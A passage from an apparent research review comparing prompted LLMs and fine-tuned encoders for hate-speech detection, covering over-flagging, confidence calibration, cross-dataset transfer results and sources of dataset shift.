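Girón and colleagues kept these cases, since dropping them would bias the results and penalise smaller models most. They added the opening tag to whatever the model had written and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, so every post got a label. Unlike the scores of Shubeli and colleagues, these probabilities depend on the text the model has just produced, including any refusal.

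Written answers can also change from run to run. In *Digital Guardians*, Weber, Huber and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the same 1,592 German newspaper comments three times with the same prompt. The model wrongly flagged 221 comments in the first run and 218 in each of the other two, a negligible difference.

### An early test on eight datasets

In 2023 it was unclear whether prompting would work for this task. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues began with encoders that had not been fine-tuned for hate speech. They appended "This text is" to each post and checked which of two words, such as "respectful" or "toxic", the encoder assigned a higher probability as the next word. That pair had the best average of the 25 they tried, so they used it for two instruction-tuned models, mT0 and FLAN-T5. For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on each dataset separately and tested it in-domain.

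The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. BERT had the highest average of the five prompted encoders.

| Dataset | BERT, prompted | mT0, prompted | FLAN-T5, prompted | RoBERTa, fine-tuned in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 52.3 | 54.5 | 83.3 | **91.3** |
| Dynabench | 45.9 | 54.1 | 58.1 | **61.8** |
| GHC (posts from Gab) | 53.1 | 56.1 | **61.5** | 59.6 |
| HatEval | 59.7 | 57.8 | 65.4 | **71.0** |
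| HateXplain | 48.9 | 56.7 | **67.1** | 60.3 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 62.2 | 74.7 | 79.4 | **90.5** |
| MLMA (tweets) | 49.5 | 45.0 | **54.4** | 47.5 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 43.1 | 54.0 | 64.4 | **76.8** |
| Average | 51.8 | 56.6 | 66.7 | 69.8 |

Prompted encoders did little better than guessing. FLAN-T5 came within about three points of the fine-tuned encoder on average and beat it on three datasets, without using any of their labels. Its earlier training on toxic language probably helped, as Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues acknowledge. mT0 was ten points behind. The result shows that an instruction-tuned model could do the task, but not that general training alone was enough.

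The word pairs were also an early sign of how much phrasing matters. Changing the pair from "positive" and "hateful" to "positive" and "offensive" made the encoders flag many more posts. Averaged over encoders and datasets, F1 on the hate class rose from 48.8 to 63.9 and F1 on the other class fell from 34.6 to 19.4, so macro-F1 stayed at 41.7.

### Over-flagging

The best-documented error of prompted LLMs is labelling harmless posts as hate. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on datasets of implicit hate, meaning hate expressed indirectly. They removed posts with profanity and kept equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts. Each prompt included six labelled examples and used one of five formats.

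They report precision and recall. Because the classes were equal in size, the share of harmless posts that a model flagged follows from these:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \text{recall} \times \left(\frac{1}{\text{precision}} - 1\right)$$

For Latent Hatred, a dataset of tweets, this gives the following approximate rates:

| Model | Yes or no | Choose A or B | Fill in "hateful" or "neutral" | Yes or no, then explain | Yes or no, then name the target |
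|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20% | 32% | 25% | 26% | 22% |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 46% | 43% | 63% | 33% | 56% |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 61% | 93% | 99% | 51% | 53% |

With two of the formats, Mixtral flagged nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues attribute such errors to mentions of sensitive groups and topics. One example is a news headline about vandals targeting the home of black women, which expresses no hatred. The models over-flagged much less on ToxiGen. Zhang and colleagues say the harmless statements in that dataset lack either a sensitive group or a sensitive topic.

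That comparison is suggestive, but the datasets differ in other ways. Latent Hatred's tweets come from the accounts of US extremist groups, so even the harmless ones may resemble hate speech in tone or subject. Fasching and Lelkes ran a cleaner test using constructed sentences that praise a group. Most of the systems they tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave these sentences average hate scores below 0.02 when they contained no slur. Naming a group therefore does not by itself cause false alarms in these later models, at least when the sentence is plainly friendly.

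LLaMA-3 still often over-flagged real posts. Shubeli and colleagues treated a label as confident if the averaged score gave either class a probability of at least 0.85, and compared the confident labels with the human ones. Of the confident labels, 7.3% were wrong in Davidson, 24.2% in HatEval and 35.2% in HateXplain, where 99% of the errors were false positives.

The prompts probably explain part of this. A question about "offensive or hateful" language suits the binarised Davidson dataset, where annotators had labelled most of the tweets in the hate class offensive. It suits HateXplain less well, because the "not hate" class there includes posts on which the three annotators reached no majority, and some of those are presumably offensive. However, posts without a majority make up only about a tenth of the class, so they are unlikely to account for most of the errors.

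LLaMA-3 nevertheless ranked HateXplain posts well, with an AUC of 0.877, so a higher threshold would remove some of these false positives.

Weaker models make more errors of every kind. Across the three datasets, 41% of the confident labels from the one-billion-parameter OLMo were wrong, compared with 22% of LLaMA-3's.

### Confidence that carries little information

If the model's wrong answers came with low confidence, a platform could send low-confidence answers to human moderators. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of measuring confidence. They asked the model to state a percentage, checked how often its answers agreed across different prompts, and read the probability of the answer token.

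Each measure of confidence stayed within a narrow range, whatever the dataset. On Latent Hatred, most of LLaMA-2's token probabilities were above 0.9, although its answers were often wrong. Its stated confidence was mostly between 70% and 80%. The example posts in the prompt had confidence values of 60%, 70% or 90%, and the model may have imitated those values.

A model whose confidence never varies can look well calibrated by accident. If its confidence is always 75%, it is perfectly calibrated on a dataset where it is right 75% of the time, and underconfident on one where it is right 95% of the time. Its confidence doesn't help anyone find the mistakes in either dataset.

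A better test is whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues measured this with an AUC, where 0.5 means that confidence does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Token probabilities gave the highest AUC for every model and dataset. Their AUC was 0.89 to 0.96 on ToxiGen, where errors were rare. It was lowest on Latent Hatred, at 0.64 to 0.67, where the models made the most mistakes.

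### Do examples or reasoning help?

Labelled examples in the prompt might show the model which comments count as hate speech in a given dataset. Weber and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on comments from German newspapers. Every prompt included the dataset's rules on hate speech, along with zero, one or four labelled comments.

| Examples in the prompt | Precision | Recall | F1, hate class |
|---|---|---|---|
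| None | 0.521 | 0.685 | 0.592 |
| One | 0.466 | 0.770 | 0.581 |
| Four | 0.510 | 0.692 | 0.587 |

The examples in the prompt did not improve F1. With one example, a hateful comment, the model caught more hate but also raised more false alarms. Adding three more comments, two of them harmless, nearly reversed the change. An earlier study cited by Weber and colleagues found that several examples gave a gain of about 25% with GPT-3, a much weaker model. Examples may matter less once a model can follow written rules, but one German dataset and one set of four comments are not enough evidence to establish that.

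Weber and colleagues then had three annotators recheck the comments where GPT-4o's zero-shot label differed from the original. The annotators changed 201 of 313 labels. On the corrected data, the zero-shot prompt had an F1 of 0.755 and the other two prompts about 0.716. This lead is not good evidence against including examples in the prompt, because the zero-shot answers determined which labels the annotators reviewed.

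The evidence on reasoning is even weaker. Zhang and colleagues call one of their formats chain-of-thought, a term for having a model reason step by step before it answers. In their version, the model answers "Yes" or "No" first and explains afterwards, so the explanation can't affect the answer. Compared with the plain yes-or-no format, this format produced fewer false positives on Latent Hatred for LLaMA-2 and Mixtral but more for GPT-3.5, and reasoning before the answer can't have caused either change.

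### Different models, different answers

A prompted LLM is not fine-tuned on a dataset that defines hate speech, so two models can classify the same text differently. Fasching and Lelkes built 958,500 hateful sentences by combining 125 group names with stock phrases and, in most cases, a call to action. They prompted four LLMs for a score between 0 and 1 without defining hate speech. They also tested two dedicated moderation models, from OpenAI and Mistral, and Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer.

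Average scores ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation model. Among the prompted LLMs, GPT-4o averaged 0.569 and Mistral Large 0.797. The standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. The systems agreed more about sexual orientation, race and gender than about education, social class or interest groups, which many definitions of hate speech leave out.

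Part of this disagreement comes from how the models use the scale. Fasching and Lelkes also asked each LLM for a yes-or-no label and estimated the score at which its answer switched. Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 usually switched between 0.4 and 0.6, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o tended to switch at lower scores. So GPT-4o's lower average score doesn't mean it would flag correspondingly fewer sentences.

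Other differences are too large for that explanation. For sentences that praised a group but referred to it with an anti-Black slur, Claude gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation model gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. In effect, Claude treated the slur as decisive, and the moderation model treated the friendly wording as decisive. Either result could be correct under some dataset's rules, so choosing a model commits a platform to one answer.

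### Models available in 2026

More recent models make far fewer errors on constructed sentences. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash on HateCheck in September 2026. Their balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on hateful sentences and accuracy on harmless ones, ranged from 0.953 to 0.966. At those scores, each model wrongly flagged at most about 9% of the harmless sentences, even if all its errors were false positives.

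The remaining errors depend partly on which group a statement targets. HateCheck contains 325 hateful sentence templates that are repeated for seven groups, so Wang and Song could change only the group and compare the labels. The label differed for at least one group in 10.5% of the templates with Hy4, 6.2% with DeepSeek, 2.2% with GLM and 0.9% with MiniMax. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other six groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often.

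The models' written explanations suggest what went wrong. Hy4 usually cited the group's protected status when the target was another group, but when it missed a statement about women, it often described the same words as personal dislike or as aimed at one individual. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women. Wang and Song point out that an explanation may not reflect the computation behind a label, but here the explanations and the labels changed together.

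The models flagged harmless sentences about some groups more often than others, mostly because HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, only for certain groups. The gap largely disappeared when Wang and Song compared sentences that were identical except for the group named.

Sentences that all four models misclassified were 9.5 times as common as they would have been if the models' errors were independent. Many of these shared errors involved abuse of individuals, which the models tended to count as hate speech but HateCheck does not. A vote among the models would not correct such errors.

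High accuracy on constructed sentences also doesn't guarantee usable results on ordinary posts. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets, sampled to represent a full day on Twitter in eight languages, and found about 0.29% hateful. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, prompted without examples, achieved high recall only with very low precision.

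When hate is this rare, even a low false positive rate means that most flagged tweets are not hateful. Suppose a detector catches 96% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 4% of the rest, which would match the 2026 models' balanced accuracy on HateCheck. In 100,000 such tweets, it would correctly flag about 278 and wrongly flag about 3,988, so only about one in 15 flagged tweets would be hateful.

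## Direct comparisons on unseen datasets

On a new dataset, a fine-tuned encoder ranks posts less accurately than on the dataset it was trained on, and a prompted LLM tends to flag too many posts. Two studies from 2026 have data on which does better, and they disagree. Shubeli and colleagues found that LLaMA-3 beat a BERT fine-tuned on a different dataset in every comparison they made. Girón and colleagues found that the better model varies by dataset. On HateXplain, which both teams used, Girón and colleagues' encoders did better than their LLMs.

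### Six transfers among three datasets

Shubeli and colleagues fine-tuned BERT separately on 4,452 Davidson tweets, 2,000 HatEval tweets and 7,334 HateXplain posts. They ran each version on test posts from the other two datasets, which makes six transfers. They then prompted three instruction-tuned LLMs on the same test posts: LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters, and OLMo with 7 billion and with 1 billion. Because every prompt included two labelled posts from elsewhere, the method was not strictly zero-shot. The scores are AUCs:

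| Source → target | BERT | LLaMA-3 8B | OLMo 7B | OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson → HatEval | 0.704 | 0.799 | **0.820** | 0.605 |
| HateXplain → HatEval | 0.655 | 0.799 | **0.820** | 0.605 |
| HatEval → Davidson | 0.703 | **0.945** | 0.924 | 0.692 |
| HateXplain → Davidson | 0.612 | **0.945** | 0.924 | 0.692 |
| Davidson → HateXplain | 0.690 | **0.877** | 0.875 | 0.666 |
| HatEval → HateXplain | 0.669 | **0.877** | 0.875 | 0.666 |
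| Mean | 0.672 | **0.874** | 0.873 | 0.654 |

The LLMs don't use the source dataset, so the six comparisons include only three distinct results for each LLM. The gap is still large. On average, BERT ranks a harmless post above a hateful one in about 33% of pairs, compared with about 13% for LLaMA-3.

LLaMA-3's lead is largest on Davidson, at 0.24 and 0.33, where the hate class best matches its prompts about offensive language. BERT trained on HateXplain, by contrast, had no training posts with a majority label of "offensive", because Shubeli and colleagues had removed them. Its score of 0.612 is the lowest BERT score in the table. LLaMA-3's lead is smallest on HatEval, at 0.10 and 0.14. Only hate against women and immigrants counts there, but the prompts do not mention this, which may be one reason why the two stronger LLMs do worst on that dataset.

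The encoder side of this comparison is fairly weak, with only one base-size model, trained once per source dataset on a few thousand posts. When Shubeli and colleagues pooled the two non-target datasets for training, its mean AUC rose slightly to 0.731, still 0.14 below LLaMA-3's.

They added ToxiGen as a fourth target, after removing every text they could match to OLMo's pretraining data. BERT had an AUC of 0.559 when trained on Davidson, 0.597 when trained on HateXplain and 0.739 when trained on HatEval. LLaMA-3 had an AUC of 0.915 and the larger OLMo 0.870. With 880 test statements, the 95% interval for LLaMA-3 runs from 0.896 to 0.933, so sampling error can't explain its lead over BERT.

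The results for the one-billion-parameter OLMo show why prompted LLMs should not be treated as one kind of detector. It did worse than the transferred BERT on five of the six main transfers. On ToxiGen its AUC was 0.357, and it was below chance with each of the ten prompts, so it tended to score harmless statements higher than harmful ones.

### Eight LLMs on five test sets

Girón and colleagues fine-tuned encoders on three source datasets. They also prompted eight instruction-tuned LLMs, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, to decide whether each test post was hate speech, without giving any examples in the prompts. They used the LLMs' scores mainly to evaluate a prompting method of their own, but these scores can also be compared with the encoders' scores.

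The table below covers every encoder run tested on a dataset other than its training set, except DeBERTa's runs trained on HateXplain and Stormfront, where the scores were inverted or the training failed.

| Test set | Transferred encoders: mean AUC | Range | Prompted LLMs: mean AUC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 0.661 | 0.568–0.748 | **0.817** | 0.718–0.877 |
| ETHOS | 0.764 | 0.692–0.835 | **0.812** | 0.713–0.853 |
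| Stormfront | 0.775 | 0.670–0.850 | **0.790** | 0.726–0.815 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | **0.716** | 0.601–0.782 | 0.671 | 0.599–0.696 |
| HateXplain | **0.687** | 0.627–0.725 | 0.606 | 0.534–0.662 |

Every LLM with at least 3 billion parameters beats the best encoder on HateCheck, but on HateXplain seven of the eight LLMs score below the worst encoder run.

The encoders' lead on Measuring Hate Speech depends on the encoder. RoBERTa and ModernBERT scored between 0.721 and 0.782, above every LLM. BERT scored 0.666 and 0.601, worse on average than the LLMs. If Girón and colleagues had tested BERT alone, as Shubeli and colleagues did, the LLMs would have led on this dataset.

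On ETHOS and Stormfront, whether fine-tuned encoders match the LLMs depends on the dataset used to train the encoders. Encoders trained on Measuring Hate Speech average about 0.80 on both test sets, roughly the same as the LLMs. Encoders trained on HateXplain score well below the LLMs, averaging 0.71 on ETHOS and 0.74 on Stormfront. On these test sets, a platform with access to a broad labelled dataset would therefore see little difference between the two methods, while one with a narrower dataset would do better by prompting an LLM.

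Over all five test sets, the LLMs average 0.739 and the encoders 0.721. The LLMs' lead comes from HateCheck, which uses constructed sentences. On the four sets of real posts, the encoders are slightly ahead, at 0.736 against 0.720. In their multilingual study *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) report a similar split. Prompted models such as LLaMA, Aya and Qwen did worse than fine-tuned encoders on most real-world test sets but generalised better on functional tests.

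Neither result resembles the lead of 0.20 that Shubeli and colleagues found.

### Why the two studies disagree about HateXplain

An 8-billion-parameter Llama has an AUC of 0.877 on HateXplain in one study and 0.562 in the other. The transferred BERT models barely differ between the studies, so the ranking reverses because of the LLM's score. The two set-ups differ in several ways at once:

| | Shubeli and colleagues | Girón and colleagues |
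|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B, 16-bit | Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit |
| Posts with majority label "offensive" | excluded | unclear; labels "collapsed" into hate and non-hate |
| Prompt | ten questions, all mentioning offensive language; two examples | one question about hate speech; no examples |
| Score | probability of "1" as the first token, averaged over ten prompts | probability of "Yes" after a written justification |
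| LLM's AUC on HateXplain | 0.877 | 0.562 |
| Transferred BERT's AUC on HateXplain | 0.669, 0.690 | 0.663, 0.707 |

**The offensive posts.** Offensive posts are the hardest to tell apart from hateful ones, and Shubeli and colleagues left them out. Suppose that Girón and colleagues kept them and counted them as "not hate". The AUC is then a weighted average,

$$\text{AUC} = (1-f)\,A_{\text{rest}} + f\,A_{\text{off}}$$

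where $f$ is the share of offensive posts in the "not hate" class, $A_{\text{off}}$ is the AUC for hateful against offensive posts, and $A_{\text{rest}}$ is the AUC for hateful posts against the rest of the class. HateXplain has 5,480 offensive posts and 8,733 normal or undecided ones, so $f$ is about 0.39. With $A_{\text{rest}}$ at 0.877, an LLM that could not distinguish hateful from offensive posts at all ($A_{\text{off}} = 0.5$) would still have an overall AUC of 0.73. To bring the total down to 0.562, it would have to score the offensive post above the hateful one in 94% of pairs, which is hard to believe.

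If Girón and colleagues instead counted the offensive posts as hate, the same calculation gives about 0.70 for an LLM that could not tell offensive posts from harmless ones. Under either assumption, the choice of posts explains at most about half of the gap. This is supported by another result from the same study, in which the 8B Llama, fine-tuned on Measuring Hate Speech, reached 0.840 on their version of HateXplain. A model can therefore separate those posts without training on any HateXplain labels.

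**Quantisation.** A quantised model stores its parameters with fewer bits, here 4 instead of 16, which saves memory but can reduce accuracy. Girón and colleagues suspect that this hurt their 8B Llama on another test. On HateXplain, their unquantised 1B Llama scored 0.534 and their unquantised models with 3, 4 and 7 billion parameters scored between 0.619 and 0.621, so something other than quantisation must have limited those scores. The 8B Llama scored 0.06 below the 3B, 4B and 7B models, which could be due to quantisation or to the change from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. The three largest models also ran with 4 bits and did about as well as the unquantised 3B, 4B and 7B models, so any damage from quantisation seems limited to this copy of Llama.

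**The read-out.** A model that has just written that a post insults Muslims is almost certain to continue with "Yes". The probabilities of Girón and colleagues therefore probably cluster near 0 and 1, although they do not report the distribution. If a detector gives only two different scores, its AUC reduces to

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{recall} + (1 - \text{false positive rate})}{2}$$

and a model that flags too much loses AUC for it, which does not happen when the scores are finely graded.

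The results of Shubeli and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. On HateXplain, 35.2% of LLaMA-3's confident labels were wrong, nearly all of them false positives. If those labels cover hateful and other posts in the usual proportions, LLaMA-3 flagged about 99% of the hateful posts and 59% of the rest. The formula then gives an AUC of about 0.70 from the labels alone, compared with 0.88 from the same model's scores with the same prompts.

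If the offensive posts are added to the "not hate" class, and the LLM flags them as often as the hateful ones, the figure falls to 0.62. Girón and colleagues' unquantised models with 3, 4 and 7 billion parameters scored at this level. The match may be a coincidence, and the calculation rests on assumptions that neither paper confirms. Still, it shows that two ordinary experimental choices would be enough to turn a strong result into a weak one.

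In their own method, Girón and colleagues replaced the single question with ten narrower ones, each with examples, and fed the answers to a small decision tree trained on other datasets. On the same HateXplain posts, this raised Mistral 7B's score from 0.621 to 0.797 and that of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma from 0.662 to 0.831. The choice of questions and the way the answers are turned into a score therefore matter a great deal, even when the model and the posts stay the same. The 8B Llama improved only from 0.562 to 0.608, which is another sign that something was wrong with that copy of the model.

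It is unclear how much the two labelled examples helped LLaMA-3. Edman and colleagues could not write a prompt with examples that matched their zero-shot prompt on English data. But in *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 61.9 without examples to 70.8 with twenty.

Together, the two papers make it very unlikely that the choice of posts or quantisation alone produced the conflict. They can't separate the effects of the question's wording, the examples and the read-out, because all three changed together. A small experiment that ran one model on one set of posts with each prompt and each read-out would separate them. Until someone does that, the 0.562 is poor evidence of what a prompted 8B model can do on HateXplain. The 0.877 is good evidence, but for a version of the dataset that leaves out many of the hardest posts.

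### Do larger LLMs do better?

Very small LLMs performed poorly in both studies. Mean AUC was 0.654 for OLMo 1B and 0.873 for OLMo 7B, although the two models also had different instruction and preference training, so size may not be the only cause. In the study by Girón and colleagues, the 1B Llama had the lowest score on every test set.

Above that size the gains soon flatten out. Averaged over the five test sets, the AUCs of Girón and colleagues' prompted LLMs are:

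| Model | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.658 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.733 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.744 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.761 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (4-bit) | 0.721 |
| Gemma 3 12B (4-bit) | 0.772 |
| Mistral Small 24B (4-bit) | 0.767 |
| Gemma 3 27B (4-bit) | 0.758 |

The 27B model does no better than the 7B one. All the models above 7B ran in 4-bit form, so quantisation may hide some benefit of size. If the read-out did push scores towards 0 and 1, that would also limit the gain from a better model. HateCheck is the exception, with AUCs of 0.835 for Mistral 7B and 0.877 for the 24B model. Functional tests have one intended answer per sentence, and a stronger model can get closer to it. Labels on collected posts also reflect a particular team's rules, which a larger model is no better able to predict.

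Results from Edman and colleagues fit this explanation. Without fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 50.4 over 17 English tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 55.3. GPT-5-mini scored higher than Qwen3 on HatEval (66.8 vs. 58.1) but lower on HateXplain's three-way labels (40.8 vs. 46.8).

The choice of model matters more in languages with less training text. Without examples in the prompt, no open LLM in *AfriHate* scored above 36.9, while GPT-4o scored 61.9. With examples, the best open model, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, reached 57.2.

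Model size seems to help more when the model is also fine-tuned on a source dataset. Cheremetiev and colleagues fine-tuned text embedding models, which turn a text into a vector as encoders do, on one dataset of implicit hate and tested them on others. The larger the model, the better it did across datasets. Girón and colleagues also fine-tuned their LLMs. After training on Measuring Hate Speech, the LLMs averaged between 0.851 and 0.910 on the other four test sets, compared with 0.738 to 0.778 for the encoders. Even the 1B Llama, which did worst when prompted, was well ahead of every encoder. Comparisons between a BERT-size encoder and a prompted LLM therefore vary both the method and the underlying model, and these results suggest that fine-tuning alone does not explain the poor transfer of BERT and RoBERTa.

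All the LLMs in the two transfer studies appeared by early 2025 and have at most 27 billion parameters. The flat results above 7 billion parameters may not hold for the much stronger models available at the end of 2026.

### When the encoder has the target's own labels

Encoders have an easier task if someone has already labelled part of the target dataset. Edman and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini, prompted without examples, with the best published result on each of their 17 tasks. GPT-5-mini averaged 55.3, and the published systems averaged 68.5. Large LLMs achieved four of the published results, including those on HatEval's main task and two of the three tasks from EDOS, a sexism dataset. Encoders achieved the other 13.

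That 13-point gap is a poor measure of hate-speech detection because the tasks differ so much. Two of them, rewriting toxic text in neutral language and marking the toxic words, are not classification. Grouping the tasks gives a clearer picture. Most scores are macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | GPT-5-mini | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main yes-or-no question of a dataset | 5 | 74.6 | 80.3 |
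| Other classification | 10 | 50.5 | 61.8 |
| Rewriting or marking text | 2 | 30.6 | 72.5 |
| All | 17 | 55.3 | 68.5 |

On the main question, such as whether a tweet is hateful or a post is sexist, GPT-5-mini is about six points behind. It falls much further behind when it must sort posts into a dataset's own categories. It scored 41.9 at sorting sexist posts from EDOS into types, while the best system scored 73.3. On HateXplain, where a model must separate hateful, offensive and normal posts, it scored 40.8 and the best system 69.9. Edman and colleagues listed the category names in their prompts without defining them, and did not optimise the prompts, so a better prompt might close part of the gap.

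The advantage appears to come from the target dataset's labels, not the encoder design. When Edman and colleagues also fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 separately on each dataset, its average rose from 50.4 to 68.0, close to that of the published systems.

Labels from the same benchmark don't always help, however. On HatEval's main task, the Qwen3 fine-tuned on HatEval's training tweets scored 55.7, eleven points below GPT-5-mini. Shubeli and colleagues note that annotators labelled tweets with certain hashtags or terms as hateful at different rates in the official training and test sets. A model fine-tuned on the training set can therefore learn associations that don't hold in the test set.

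Weber and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a BERT model on a dataset of German newspaper comments. GPT-4o had the dataset's rules in its prompt, while the dataset's makers had fine-tuned BERT on its comments. With one example comment in the prompt, GPT-4o caught 77% of the hateful comments and wrongly flagged about 23% of the others. BERT caught 85% and wrongly flagged 46%. GPT-4o's F1 score for the hate class was 0.581 and BERT's was 0.472, but BERT's developers had chosen its threshold to favour recall because moderators wanted to miss as few hateful comments as possible. On the F2 score, which gives recall more weight, GPT-4o had a smaller lead, with 0.681 against 0.644, and without the example comment the two models were equal.

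The recheck described earlier suggests that many labels in that dataset are wrong, which would make the outcome less surprising, since noisy labels hurt a model that learns from them. The outcome still shows that a written rulebook can help an LLM as much as thousands of labelled comments help an encoder, at least when the rulebook is clear and the labels are noisy.

In *AfriHate*, GPT-4o with twenty examples generally did worse than AfroXLMR, an encoder for African languages, fine-tuned on the target data. But when AfroXLMR was fine-tuned only on the language being tested, GPT-4o did far better on the hate class in a few languages, by 46 points in Yoruba and 44 in Algerian Arabic.

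### A test on ordinary tweets

All the comparisons so far use datasets with far more hate than a platform would normally see. Tonneau and colleagues tested both kinds of detector on their representative sample of tweets in eight languages, without fine-tuning on those tweets. For each language, they chose the best of several supervised classifiers (models trained on labelled examples), including Google's Perspective API. None of the chosen classifiers had a threshold that gave both high precision and high recall, which was also the problem with GPT-5.1.

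The supervised classifiers were more useful for ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. Since only about 0.29% of all tweets are hateful, moderators who read those top-scoring tweets would still go through roughly 22 for every hateful one, compared with about 345 if they read at random. Tonneau and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to give each tweet a single label, so moderators would have no order in which to read the tweets it flagged. Shubeli and colleagues got finely graded scores from much smaller LLMs by reading the token probabilities, and those scores ranked posts better than a transferred BERT did, but nobody in these studies tried this on a representative sample.

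## Differences in the texts: sampling, topic, time and the share of hate

A labelled dataset is a sample from a joint distribution $P(x, y)$, where $x$ is a post and $y$ is its label, 1 for hate and 0 for not hate. Dataset shift is any difference between this distribution in the source dataset and in the target. The distribution splits into two factors:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

$P(x)$ is how often each post occurs, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that annotators give that post a particular label. In covariate shift, only $P(x)$ differs, so the target dataset contains a different mix of posts, but annotators would label any given post the same way. In concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ differs, so annotators would label the same post differently.

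Prior shift is a difference in the overall share of hateful posts, $\pi$:

$$\pi = P(y=1) = \sum_x P(x)\,P(y=1 \mid x)$$

This share can't change unless one of the two factors does, so prior shift never occurs alone. It still deserves separate treatment because it affects only some metrics. In pure prior shift, the hateful and harmless posts in the target each resemble their counterparts in the source, and only the proportions differ.

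Covariate shift may look harmless, since a detector that knew the right label for every possible post would lose nothing. But an encoder learns from cues, and the share of posts with a given cue that are hateful depends on $P(x)$. For a word $c$,

$$P(y=1 \mid c) = \sum_{x \text{ containing } c} P(x \mid c)\,P(y=1 \mid x)$$

Suppose that "football" occurs only in match reports, which are never hateful, and in insults to female commentators, which always are. If a search for sexist tweets returns nine insults for every match report, 90% of the tweets with "football" are hateful. In ordinary traffic, with one insult for every 99 reports, 1% are. The word is therefore a good cue for hate in the search results but nearly useless in ordinary traffic, even though the labels of individual tweets are the same.

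### How posts get into a dataset

The football example is close to a real case. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) ranked the words in Waseem and Hovy's dataset by how strongly each correlates with the abusive label. The dataset contains many tweets about women as football commentators, and the top ten words included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". In the Founta dataset, which is much closer to a random sample of Twitter, the top ten were all swear words, slurs or insults.

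They then trained FastText, a simple classifier based on word vectors, on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most about 5% were abusive, so no more than about one flag in 14 was correct.

The search terms used to collect a dataset can correlate with its labels. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, the search term "WomenAgainstFeminism" correlates with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones. When Wiegand and colleagues deleted the 17 search terms from the dataset, in-domain F1 fell from 80.5 to 76.3. Deleting 25 topic words instead lowered it to 74.7. Words correlate with abuse in other datasets too. In one that covers anti-Semitism, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" are in abusive posts, and in a Facebook dataset even common Arabic first names correlate with abuse.

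The study also trained the classifier on each of six datasets and tested it on the others, after merging all labels into abusive and not abusive. The table shows the results on Founta, where a classifier trained on Founta itself scored 87.3. Explicit abuse here means abusive posts that contain a word from a lexicon of abusive terms.

| Trained on | Posts chosen | Number of posts | Explicit share of abuse | F1, own dataset | F1, Founta |
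|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia comments) | nearly at random | 312,737 | 77% | 88.2 | 85.8 |
| Razavi (mixed sources) | nearly at random | 1,525 | 65% | 83.3 | 73.3 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | by topic | 15,000 | 33% | 70.4 | 65.9 |
| Waseem and Hovy (Twitter) | by topic | 16,165 | 44% | 80.5 | 60.9 |
| Warner (mixed sources) | by topic | 3,438 | 51% | 71.8 | 55.7 |

The sampling method fits the order better than size or platform does, but it varies together with the source of the texts and the share of explicit abuse. Razavi, with 1,525 posts, transfers better than Waseem and Hovy's dataset, which has more than ten times as many. Waseem and Hovy's is also the only other Twitter dataset in the table, so sharing a platform doesn't explain the order either.

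Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated some of these factors by applying both sampling methods to the same corpus. They drew 20,000 comments at a time from the Wikipedia collection, either at random or by searching for topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism", and trained and tested a support vector machine within each sample. F1 on the abusive class was 65.6 for the random samples and 52.0 for the topic samples. On a second corpus, from the Civil Comments platform, the figures were 33.7 and 28.9.

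Sampling by topic made abuse harder to detect in both corpora, but the difference between the corpora was larger than the difference between the sampling methods. Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the texts can matter more than the sampling strategy. However, their two corpora were annotated separately, so the difference between sources includes some difference in labelling. They also trained and tested within each sample, so their results measure how hard a sample is, not how well a detector trained on it transfers. The football test stayed on one platform, so the same objection does not apply to it.

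Some dataset makers have tried to avoid keyword lists. The organisers of HASOC 2020, a shared task on hateful and offensive content, trained a weak classifier on two earlier datasets and used it to select candidate tweets (*Overview of the HASOC track at FIRE 2020*, 2021). In one case it selected about 2,600 of 35,000 tweets. The organisers also added a random 5% of the tweets it had rejected. A classifier trained on older datasets will tend to find hate that resembles the hate in those datasets, and only the random 5% offsets this.

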